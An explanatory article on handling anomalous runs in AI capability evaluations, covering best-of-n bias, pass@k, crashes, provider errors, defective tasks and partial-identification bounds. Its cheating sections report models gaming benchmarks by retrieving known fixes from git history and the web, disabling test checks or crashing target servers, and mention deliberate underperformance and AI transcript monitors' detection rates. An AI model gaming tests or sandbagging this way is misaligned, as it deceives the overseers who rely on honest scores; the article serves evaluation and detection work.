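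Several recent definitions would exclude the dart player. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum probability of success on a task, to exclude lucky guesses. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires average performance significantly above a baseline, even after small changes in wording. It also separates latent capabilities, which prompting can bring out, from absent ones, which the model could acquire only through training. One run at 90 alongside nine near 63 doesn't establish the higher level under these definitions, though it may be a reason to look for a latent capability.

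Philosophers have long analysed a person's ability to do something as meaning that they would do it if they tried. The conditional analysis of model abilities adapts this idea to AI, so that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. These conditions include the prompt, the sampling settings and the software around the model.

"Trying" here means only that the best explanation of the model's output is that it is aiming at the task. An evaluator can test this by changing the input. If a model is trying when it answers 57 to 23 + 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to answer 57 to every question fails the first check, so its correct answer is a coincidence.

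A model has an ability if it can succeed under some conditions, so poor results under other conditions don't show that it lacks the ability. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard rules, which remove its reasoning after every move, and 99.9% in a custom setup that let it keep that reasoning. The average of the two scores would not describe its performance in either setup. If the logs showed that the run that scored 90 also had different conditions, such as a longer time limit, the evaluator could repeat the test with that limit. A series of scores near 90 would show that the model has the ability and that the ordinary time limit had hidden it.

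If the conditions were the same in all ten runs, a single score of 90 does not meet the account's requirement of reliability. A program that picks tokens at random has some chance of producing any correct answer, but nobody would say that it can solve the problems. How much reliability to require depends on the task, and for some harmful behaviour a single instance may be enough to cause concern.

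The condition about trying matters most for models that refuse requests. Suppose a model refuses eight of ten requests to attack a test server and succeeds in the two attacks it attempts. An evaluator who reported its 20% average success rate as its ability would mislead readers, because all eight failures were refusals. Still, two attempts are little evidence, and the account advises caution when a model rarely tries.

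### When one success is enough

One successful run can be enough to show a capability if it produces something that other people can check and reuse. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, AI models had five runs each to shorten the time needed to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy. Claude Fable's best run produced a program that took 1.828 seconds, compared with a previous record of 1.978. Someone who wants the faster program does not need the average of the five runs, and can time the program again without using the model.

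Security flaws are similar. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, as Business Standard describes it, concerns whether a model can find unknown flaws and build working exploits against well-defended systems largely by itself. During testing, GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, Google's browser engine. Those two exploits would be just as dangerous however many other attempts had failed, although more failures would mean that finding another would probably take more attempts.

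### Best runs and safety thresholds

The Princeton researchers quote NIST's draft guide AI 800-2 as saying that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour. Some developers do this and others don't, and practice sometimes varies within a single document.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences, and designs new ones that should score highly. The company Dyno Therapeutics had given the same task to 57 people with skills in machine learning and biology. Anthropic ran the model eight times and set two thresholds for its mean performance, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the top human score.

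On prediction, Mythos 5.1 passed the first threshold and the 90th percentile, and one of its eight runs beat the top participant. Anthropic reported that run as notable, but the second threshold applies to the mean, so the run did not count as crossing it. If the threshold had applied to the best run, the same eight scores would have crossed it.

The model's high mean is better evidence than its winning run that it outperforms most of the participants. Even if the model's eight runs were no better than the scores of eight more people from the same pool, one of them would have the highest of the 65 scores 12% of the time (8/65).

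Another test in the same system card has a threshold that depends on the best result. It measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade the screening used by gene-synthesis companies. For a "low concern" result, the model must meet all five grading criteria for all ten target pathogens with at least one method, so failures with other methods don't matter. "High concern" would require success with every method. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only one of the ten pathogens, and only once, so it was far below even the lower threshold.

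*Section 2*, a summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, mixes best results and averages in a single table. Mythos Preview's best speedup on a kernel optimisation task was 399-fold, compared with 190-fold for Claude Opus 4.6 and 252-fold for the older Opus 4.5. For training a language model, the table gives average speedups, and there Opus 4.6 beats Opus 4.5 by 34-fold to 17-fold. Opus 4.5 may be better than Opus 4.6 at optimising kernels, or it may have had one lucky run, and we can't tell which from the best scores alone.

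Developers also use best results to argue that a model falls short of a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the Mythos 5.2 system card on a biology exercise in which teams worked with the model. No team's report had so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A low maximum is stronger evidence against a dangerous ability than a low average, because it means even the best team did poorly. But thezvi objects that Anthropic should say how high a number would have triggered the threshold.

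### How the best score grows with the number of runs

If F(x) is the probability that one run scores x or less, the probability that all of n independent runs do so is F(x)ⁿ, which is therefore the distribution of the best score. For normally distributed scores, the average gap between the best score and the mean is as follows.

| Number of runs | Gap in standard deviations | Gap in points if the standard deviation is 1.5 |
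|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.9 |

A model with a true average of 63 will have a best score of about 65.3 after ten runs and 66.8 after 100, without having improved. If one evaluator runs a model ten times and another runs an equally good model 50 times, the second model will have the higher best score 83% of the time (50/60). Even a model that is 2 points worse on average will tend to have the higher best score if it has 100 runs and the better model has three.

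The best score also favours erratic models. The two agents in *Accelerate Bench* with standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points would have best-of-ten scores about 3.8 and 6.8 points above their averages, if their scores were normally distributed.

But selecting the best of ten ordinary runs can't explain a score of 90. That score is 18 standard deviations above 63, and the best of 1,000 ordinary runs would score only about 68.

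### METR's composite agent

Picking the best result separately for each task inflates a score much more than picking the best whole run. Within one run, good luck on some tasks partly cancels bad luck on others, but an evaluator who picks task by task keeps only the good luck.

One example is the November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR summarises a model's performance as a time horizon, which is how long people take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR also calculated that an imaginary agent matching the best-performing agent on every task would have a time horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that might be faulty.

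METR used the composite to check whether its tasks could measure longer time horizons than current agents had reached, and did not present the 10 hours as any model's ability. It warned that the figure was biased significantly upwards, because it takes the luckiest agent on each task and may include runs in which the agent cheated. METR did not think anyone could build a composite agent that came close to this level with only one attempt per task.

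The bias can be very large. If 20 agents each have a 10% chance of solving any task, and each makes one attempt, their composite will solve about 88% of the tasks. Real agents also have different strengths, so luck may not explain all of the difference between 10 hours and 2 hours 42 minutes.

### Repeating the extreme result

An evaluator who suspects that a high score was luck can run the test again. The best of ten runs is biased upwards because the evaluator chose it for its score, but a fresh run isn't. If ordinary runs average 63 and the best of ten scored 65.3, fresh runs will still average 63. The evaluator should report the fresh runs separately, to give readers an estimate free of that bias.

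An extreme result may be real even if a few more runs don't repeat it. If the model scores 90 in one run out of ten on average, there is a 35% chance that none of ten new runs will score 90. The evaluator needs 29 new runs for a 95% chance of seeing that score again.

Repeating only the doubtful tasks takes less compute. In a correction to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that an improved detector had found 11 problems that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. The problems came from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and ran the 11 problems again, and the agents still solved eight. The overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

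### Stating the number of attempts

Pass@k counts rare successes without relying on one lucky run, provided that the evaluator states k. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of 87%. Pass@100 is the relevant figure for an attacker who can make 100 attempts and recognise which ones worked, while pass@1 is relevant for a customer who has to rely on the first answer.

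Further attempts help most when a model's answers to the same question vary. NIST gives the example of two sets of questions, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each set, but their answers to the same question varied more on the logic set, so allowing several attempts should raise the score more there.

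Ruling out a rare ability takes many attempts. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. An evaluator needs 299 failures in a row to exclude a rate of 1% with 95% confidence.

Another cautious option is to use the upper end of an uncertainty range instead of the best observed result. METR did this when it estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become by April 2026. It projected the time horizon forward many times, each time from resampled data, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, 13 hours 25 minutes. This upper bound accounts for measurement uncertainty, whereas the highest score in a set of runs depends heavily on the number of runs.

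### Forecasting rare behaviour

A model may receive billions of requests after its release, far more than an evaluator can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict from a few hundred queries how a model will behave over tens of thousands. For each query they measure the probability p that the model gives a particular unwanted response, which can be above zero even if the response never appears in the evaluation. They then estimate the largest such probability in a bigger set of queries.

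The method converts each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores follow the upper end of a Gumbel distribution, one of three forms that extreme values tend to take. The logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is then approximately linear, aψ + b. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a share of 1/n, which gives the score that about one query in n will exceed.

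On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 1 in 10,000, and one query in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000. Then −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is a factor of 0.75. Another tenfold increase gives 5.2, so one query in 10,000 should have a probability above about 1 in 180. The next gives 3.9, so one in 100,000 should have a probability above about 1 in 49.

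Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of sizes and models they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten and the average error was about 50-fold, so some forecasts were very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of about 250-fold. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

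The forecasts depend on only ten queries, so they can vary considerably with the sample. They also assume that people will send the same kinds of queries after release as the evaluator did in the test, but attackers who adapt to the model will send different kinds.

With only ten overall scores, an evaluator can't use this method to estimate how often a run will reach 90%. But on a 500-question test, a run at 90% solves about 135 more questions than a run at 63%. The evaluator can rerun those extra questions 20 times each and measure how often the model solves them. If it almost never does, the evaluator should check whether the 90% run was done under different conditions or graded incorrectly.

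## What causes extreme runs, and can the cause be found?

Discarding an extreme run assumes that its score came from a different process, such as a failing server, while giving it full weight assumes that the score came from the model's own spread of results. Ordinary variation of a point or two cannot explain a score like 35, so many tasks must have gone wrong together.

On many benchmarks, each task starts with a fresh copy of the model and its own workspace, so a bad decision in one task can't affect the others. An extreme score is then more likely to come from a shared fault or a changed setting than from a single decision by the model. But when a run is one long project, or the agent keeps notes between tasks, a single decision can determine the whole score.

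| Cause | Usual effect on the score | When it makes one run stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and tight resource limits | Down | The fault or the limit affects only that run |
| Errors at the model's provider | Down | An outage or heavy traffic coincides with that run |
| A changed setting | Up or down | Only that run has the new setting |
| Cheating | Up | The model can reach the answers only in that run |
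| Defective tasks | Up or down | Almost never, because all runs use the same tasks |

### Crashes and resource limits

An agent on a coding benchmark usually works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and a share of a machine's memory and processors. If the agent's programs exceed the memory limit, the system shuts the container down. In February 2026 Anthropic measured the effect of resource limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, by running the same Claude model on the same tasks at six resource settings. The strictest setting gave each container exactly the resources that the benchmark specifies and shut it down as soon as it used more, while the loosest had no cap.

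Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts at the strictest setting to 2.1% with three times the specified resources and 0.5% with no cap. The score rose by 6 percentage points between the strictest setting and no cap. Up to three times the specified resources, however, the change in score was within what chance would explain (p = 0.40), although the crash rate fell by 3.7 percentage points. According to Anthropic, most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway, because the agent ran out of memory while exploring rather than while working towards a correct solution. The scores alone can't prove this, since preventing those crashes could add at most 3.7 points, so the explanation rests mainly on what Anthropic saw the agents doing.

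Beyond three times the specified resources, errors fell by only another 1.6 points but the score rose by almost 4, so the drop in errors can't explain the whole gain. The extra memory also let the agent use approaches that fail under tighter limits, such as installing large software libraries. On one statistics task, some models install the standard data-science tools first and run out of memory before writing any code, while others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The crash is logged as an infrastructure error, but the model's choice of approach caused it.

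Resource limits have too small an effect to lower a score from 63 to 35. If nine runs had no resource cap and the tenth had the strictest one, the tenth would score about 57, which is just low enough for Grubbs's test to reject it as an outlier. The effect also varies between benchmarks. When Anthropic gave agents five times the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, the score rose by only 1.54 points.

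### How dropping crashed attempts raises the score

If most crashed attempts would have failed anyway, leaving them out of the average makes the model look better than it is. Let c be the share of attempts that crash, s the success rate of the attempts that finish, and r the rate at which the crashed attempts would have succeeded. Without any crashes, the score would be

(1 − c)s + cr

Suppose a fraction c of attempts crash, the rest succeed at rate s, and the crashed attempts would have succeeded at a lower rate r if they had finished. Dropping the crashed attempts gives a success rate of s, which is too high by c(s − r), while counting them as failures gives (1 − c)s, which is too low by cr.

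Suppose that 5.8% of attempts crash, 65% of the others succeed, and 10% of the crashed ones would have succeeded. Without crashes, the score would be 61.8%. Dropping the crashed attempts gives 65.0%, while counting them as failures gives 61.2%. Dropping them is more accurate only if they would have succeeded more than half as often as the others.

A power cut that stops a whole run is unrelated to what the agent was doing, so r equals s and dropping the lost attempts causes no bias. Bias appears when hard tasks or wasteful strategies make crashes more likely. An evaluator who discards crashed attempts therefore needs to know why they crashed, and a log message such as "container out of memory" is not enough to establish the cause.

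### Errors at the model's provider

Many evaluators access a model through a hosting provider, whose errors usually lower the score. The research group Epoch AI ran several openly available models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits. Others returned empty or cut-off answers, or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed, which substantially lowered some providers' scores. It chose this rule to compare providers, but it normally reruns a test until no errors remain.

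Provider errors can easily affect one run but not the next. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slowed the model's replies, but did not measure the effect. It recommends spreading runs over several days and times of day.

Settings can affect scores more than outages do. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark between its own interface and the standard one. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. An evaluator who accidentally used the wrong interface in one run could get a score almost as far from the others as the 35, and the error log might be empty because every request would have worked.

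### Cheating

Cheating raises scores, and is sometimes discovered because a score is anomalous. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a model in training at the AI company Poolside. Its score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, jumped 20% over a weekend to about 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, but it did not improve similarly on other benchmarks. The agent had found the correct fixes in the project's git history, the record of all changes to the code. After Poolside removed that record, its reviewers found agents searching for the fixes on GitHub, in web archives and in software package registries.

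Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) report the largest recent audit in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They examined 3,810 passing attempts from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. They counted a pass as cheating only if the transcript showed a concrete way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection to the grade. On 49 SWE-bench Pro tasks that both models passed, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 24% and Claude Fable 5 on 73%. The later Fable 5.1 cheated on 11% of 36 passed tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on none of 96. Rates were much lower on most other benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, they were between 1% and 13% for every model except GPT-6 Astra, which again had none.

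The drop for the newest models may not mean they are more honest. Luo and colleagues did not give all models the same access to the internet or git history, so the answers may have been harder for the newest ones to reach. Cheating did affect the scores, though. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the 49 tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13.

Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reported much lower rates in November 2025. They searched CAISI's old transcripts and found that models succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of attempts on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. On SWE-bench Verified, models looked up later versions of the code in 0.1% of attempts and disabled test checks in 0.2%. In 4.8% of attempts on an internal version of CVE-Bench, they crashed the target server instead of exploiting the assigned security flaw. CAISI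 gives all four figures as lower bounds.

The two sets of figures are hard to compare because CAISI's percentages include failed attempts and older models, while Scale AI's cover only tasks that the models passed. The definitions also differ. CAISI's definition covers any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood, because even an unintentional shortcut makes the score misleading.

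An audit that finds cheating also doesn't show how much the cheating adds to a score. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by Jain for the coding-tool company Cursor, measured both. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro and found that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix. When Jain removed the git history, restricted internet access and reran the benchmark, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had supplied about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only about 14, so the model could apparently solve around three quarters of those tasks without them. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

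If a model cheats equally often in every run, all ten scores rise together and none stands out. If one run scores 90 while the other nine stay near 63, the answers must have been easier to reach in that run, perhaps because someone left internet access on. The drops of 14 and 21 points in Jain's experiment indicate how large a gap that mistake could produce.

Models can also underperform deliberately, which lowers the score, and METR (2025) warns that transcripts may not reveal some forms of it.

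### Defective tasks

Every run of a benchmark uses the same tasks, so a defective task distorts all the runs in the same direction. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends using it.

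Most of the faults OpenAI describes make correct solutions fail. Some tests require details that the instructions don't mention, and some instructions leave out requirements or point towards the wrong behaviour. Tests that check too little let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%. Luo and colleagues found many undeserved passes that showed no evidence of cheating, including those on 29 of the 104 tasks that GPT-5.1 Codex passed.

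Suppose the tests for 30% of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct solution, and a model solves 90% of the remaining tasks. It will score about 63% in every run. Because the scores will agree closely, no method that compares runs can reveal the fault. Someone has to examine the tasks and their tests to find it.

On that imaginary benchmark, a score of 90 would be strong evidence of cheating, because no run could score above 70 without it. High scores on SWE-bench Pro are harder to interpret, because the best models had reached 80.3% by the time of OpenAI's audit and so must have been passing some of the broken tasks.

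The defects an audit finds depend on which attempts it examines. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports a review of 138 problems that the model o3 did not consistently solve. Reviewing such problems is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it will miss most tests that accept bad work. Luo and colleagues examined only passes, so they could find tests that accept bad work but not tests that reject correct work.

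### Reading the transcripts

Error logs record crashes and refused requests, but not whether a model copied an answer. Detecting copying requires reading the transcript. Transcripts can be very long, so evaluators increasingly have AI models read them first.

CAISI began with AI reviewers that flagged too much, such as any internet search, and had people check the results and refine the instructions. It combines the verdicts of several models because a single model occasionally produces false positives and false negatives. Telling the reviewers each task's intended solution made them considerably more reliable.

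Published accuracy figures for AI reviewers vary widely. In METR's test on transcripts that people had already checked, the best reviewers caught 80 to 90% of the problem runs at a 5% false-alarm rate. That is good enough if cheating is common, but not if it is rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, a reviewer that catches 85% of them would flag about 8 or 9, along with about 50 innocent runs. If half of the runs involve cheating, about 94% of its flags would be correct. METR cautions that its collection contains few natural examples and that many of the prompted ones are obvious.

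Subtler cheating is harder to detect. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, used an AI model to write 517 coding transcripts, some with cheating designed to be hard to spot. The best reviewer, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it compared several. F1 falls with both misses and false alarms, so it is not the share of cheating caught. Reviewers did better when a group contained more honest transcripts. An evaluator with one strange run and nine ordinary ones should therefore show the reviewer some of the ordinary runs too.

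Reviewers tend to agree on clear cases and disagree on the rest. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two AI judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs, but each matched the human label on only 19 of 25 cases, which were chosen mainly for their difficulty. Two of the Scale AI researchers labelled the same 39 passes as legitimate, undeserved or cheating, and disagreed on eight. The AI judges of Luo and colleagues matched the human label on all 31 passes where the two researchers agreed.

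Some disagreements are about what counts as cheating. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to write an image-rendering program and found a similar, well-known program on its author's website. The agent used that program as inspiration without copying it, as a human engineer might.

### Running the test again

An evaluator who suspects a particular cause can test it by rerunning the evaluation with only that condition changed, such as the memory limit or internet access, and checking whether the score changes. Anthropic's and Jain's experiments both work this way, and they give better evidence of a cause's effect than reading transcripts can. But a rerun can't recreate a past outage, and an ordinary score on the rerun doesn't show what went wrong the first time.

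Replaying a run can also give false reassurance that a task has been fixed. Luo and colleagues repaired a SWE-bench Pro task by removing the answer from the git history, and the answer no longer appeared when they replayed the recorded commands. But in seven new attempts, one agent found another copy elsewhere in the container. The replay had missed this copy because it only repeated the route taken in the old attempt.

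### What the software does with errors

Whether a crash produces an extreme score can depend on how the evaluation software handles errors. Inspect, a widely used tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), by default stops the whole evaluation at the first error in any attempt, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*. The evaluator can then rerun the failed attempts and keep the completed ones. Inspect can also tolerate errors and leave the failed attempts out of the score, or grade whatever an attempt had produced before the error.

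Suppose the server in the running example crashes after 56% of the tasks. With the default setting, the run stops without a final score. If Inspect is set to continue despite errors, it reports a normal-looking score of about 63%, based on the tasks completed before the crash. If it grades the unfinished attempts, nearly all of them fail and the score is about 35%, an obvious outlier.

Tolerating a limited share of errors can also distort the result. An evaluator can set Inspect to accept errors in up to 10% of attempts, which could leave 50 tasks missing from a 500-task benchmark. Suppose a model would have solved 315 of the 500 tasks, or 63%. It could score 70% if it would have failed all the missing tasks, or 59% if it would have solved them all.

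UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes the model's failures from the grader's. If the model ignores the required answer format, the built-in pattern-matching graders mark the answer wrong. If an AI grader gives an unreadable verdict, Inspect leaves the attempt out of the average. With one correct answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict, Inspect reports 50%, because only the first two count. The log records the reason for each result, so a reader can check how many attempts were left out.

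Inspect does not retry failed attempts by default, according to UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry*. Retrying can raise the score if certain tasks trigger the errors, because the model then gets extra chances at those tasks. UK AISI advises evaluators who use retries to check whether the results of retried attempts differ significantly from the others.

Some evaluators exclude whole tasks before the test begins. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for several models in 2025, because the other 23 did not run on its systems. It reported a score of 54.6% for GPT-4.1, or 52.1% if the missing problems counted as failures. If the model had solved all 23, the score would have been 56.7%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 489 problems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 484 for Epoch AI's own tests, while later Anthropic releases used all 500.

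A fixed exclusion list doesn't depend on what a model does during a run, so it avoids the bias from dropping crashed attempts. It still makes comparisons between developers less reliable. The gap between 52.1% and 54.6% is larger than many score differences between competing models.

### Classifying runs without their scores

METR found some of its cheating examples by investigating anomalous scores. Investigating these scores is a quick way to find problems, but it can't show whether extreme runs are usually faulty, because nobody examines the ordinary ones as closely. METR says its collection of examples does not show how often cheating occurs.

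To find out what causes extreme runs, an evaluator would use the logs to classify every run as faulty or not before looking at the scores. If the runs with recorded faults turned out to be the extreme ones, the extreme scores in that test would have come from a different process than the rest. If the extreme runs had no more faults than the others, they would probably reflect the model's own behaviour. The evaluator could also use the results to set the priors for a mixture model.

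Besides the conversation between the model and its tools, the logs would need to record each container's resource limits and shutdowns, errors and cut-off replies from the provider, software versions, network requests, and the files that the grader read. Jain did not tell the auditor whether an attempt had passed, which would have been an obvious clue, but the auditor still relied on the transcript.

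*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the additional records help. Its system tracks what an agent could read or change and what reached the grader, and uses AI auditors for questions the records alone can't answer. It flags a forbidden action whether or not the action improved the score. The system reached a verdict on 126 of 144 test runs, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. It wrongly flagged three honest runs and missed two in which the agent had cheated. In a separate test, an AI model that saw the transcript and the result, but none of the infrastructure records, was right only 36% of the time. It missed 65% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs.

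That is far worse than METR's reviewers did, perhaps because many of METR's examples were obvious. The 96% may also be optimistic, because Zheng and colleagues replayed known cheating attempts and gave some of the honest agents guidance on solving the task properly, which made the categories clearer than they would be in an ordinary evaluation. A full analysis cost $5 to $10 per attempt, or $2,500 to $5,000 for one run of a 500-task benchmark, though the automatic checks that need no AI model took under two minutes each. Even with these records, the system reached no verdict on 18 of the 144 runs.

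## Do capability scores meet the assumptions of these methods?

Grubbs's test, the robust estimators and the mixture models all assume that sound runs don't influence one another and that their scores scatter roughly symmetrically around one centre. They also assume that contaminated runs are a minority and that there are enough runs to show what is normal. Scores on whole benchmarks often meet these assumptions, but scores on single tasks usually don't.

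### One success in ten attempts

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times and passes once. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the mean is 0.1. The median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean, because dropping even one score from each end removes the only success. The standard deviation is 0.316, so Grubbs's ratio is 0.9/0.316, or 2.85. That is well above the critical value of 2.29 and is the highest value possible with ten scores. Grubbs's test would therefore discard the only success and leave a pass rate of 0%.

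With two successes, the ratio falls to 1.90 and the test keeps both. A second success therefore raises the reported pass rate from 0% to 20%.

| Successes in ten | Mean | Mean after Grubbs's test | 20% trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | 17% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 70% | 70% | 83% | 100% |
| 9 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

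These errors don't cancel out on a hard benchmark. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task and makes ten attempts at each, the expected score is 10% with the mean, 6.1% after Grubbs's test and 0.1% with the median.

The other methods have the same problem. With one success in ten attempts, the median absolute deviation is zero, so any rule that scales distances by it would divide by zero. A mixture model can't detect contamination from the passes and failures on one task. If a fraction ε of attempts are contaminated, and sound attempts pass with probability p and contaminated ones with probability q, the overall pass probability is (1 − ε)p + εq. A single process with that pass rate would produce the same distribution of results. Models with a lapse rate avoid this limitation only by comparing tasks of different difficulty.

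The usual error bars are also unreliable here. They rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that these error bars are usually far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred data points. For one success in ten attempts, the standard formula gives 10% plus or minus 19 points, which extends below zero, while an exact interval runs from 0.3% to 45%. If Grubbs's test has already removed the success, the formula gives 0% plus or minus 0 points.

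### Bounds on the true pass rate

Pass/fail results can still narrow the range of possible true pass rates. In *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, Horowitz and Manski (1995) assume an upper limit on the share of bad data and work out which true values are compatible with the observed data.

Let P be the observed pass rate and ε the share of contaminated attempts. Then P = (1 − ε)p + εq, and solving for the true rate gives

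p = (P − εq)/(1 − ε)

The evaluator doesn't know q, but it must lie between 0 and 1. The true rate therefore lies between (P − ε)/(1 − ε), if every contaminated attempt passed, and P/(1 − ε), if every one failed, with the range cut off at 0 and 1.

With P = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the bounds are 0.44 and 0.56. More attempts measure P more precisely but give no information about q, so the interval doesn't shrink. With only a few attempts, P is also uncertain, which widens the interval further.

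The formula assumes that contamination is independent of how an attempt would otherwise have ended. A memory limit that mostly stops attempts already going badly breaks this assumption. Manski and Horowitz call the more general case corrupted data, and there the bounds widen to P − ε and P + ε, or 0.40 and 0.60 in the example. The pass rate without faults would be 0.60 if faults turned a tenth of all attempts from passes into failures, and 0.40 if they turned a tenth from failures into passes.

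*Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992), an earlier version of the paper, applies both kinds of bounds to US household incomes. The Census Bureau had filled in missing answers for up to 12.1% of households, and it estimated that 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000. The true share could be from 44.8% to 58.6% among households that answered fully, and from 39.4% to 63.6% among all households in the survey, including those that didn't answer. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes how economists later applied such bounds to school test scores that might not be valid for every student.

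Horowitz and Manski consider it more natural to report the bounds than a single robust estimate. They argue that although an evaluator can calculate a median without assuming a value of ε, nobody can then say how far the median might be from the truth. An evaluator who chooses a median because it resists contamination has already assumed that less than half of the data is bad.

The same approach gives much narrower bounds for the ten benchmark runs. If at most one run in ten is contaminated and we ignore sampling error, the mean of the sound runs is between 59.4 (if the run that scored 65 is the bad one) and 62.8 (if the run that scored 35 is). Their median is between 62 and 63, a gap of 1 point, compared with 11 points on a single task with the same ε. The gap is smaller here because nine of the ten scores are close together.

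### Scores with more than one centre

Partial credit gives more detail than pass or fail, but the scores may still form separate groups. In SaaS-Bench, agents carry out office work in web applications and earn points for each part of a task they complete. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports three attempts by several models at one expense-reimbursement task.

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt | Mean | Median |
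|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Gemini's 0.70 and Qwen's 0.10 look anomalous beside each model's other two scores, but each would be an ordinary score for the other model. In each run, both models seem to have either stalled early or completed most of the task. Qwen's median score is seven times Gemini's, but its mean is less than twice Gemini's. Gemini's median is no higher than Doubao's.

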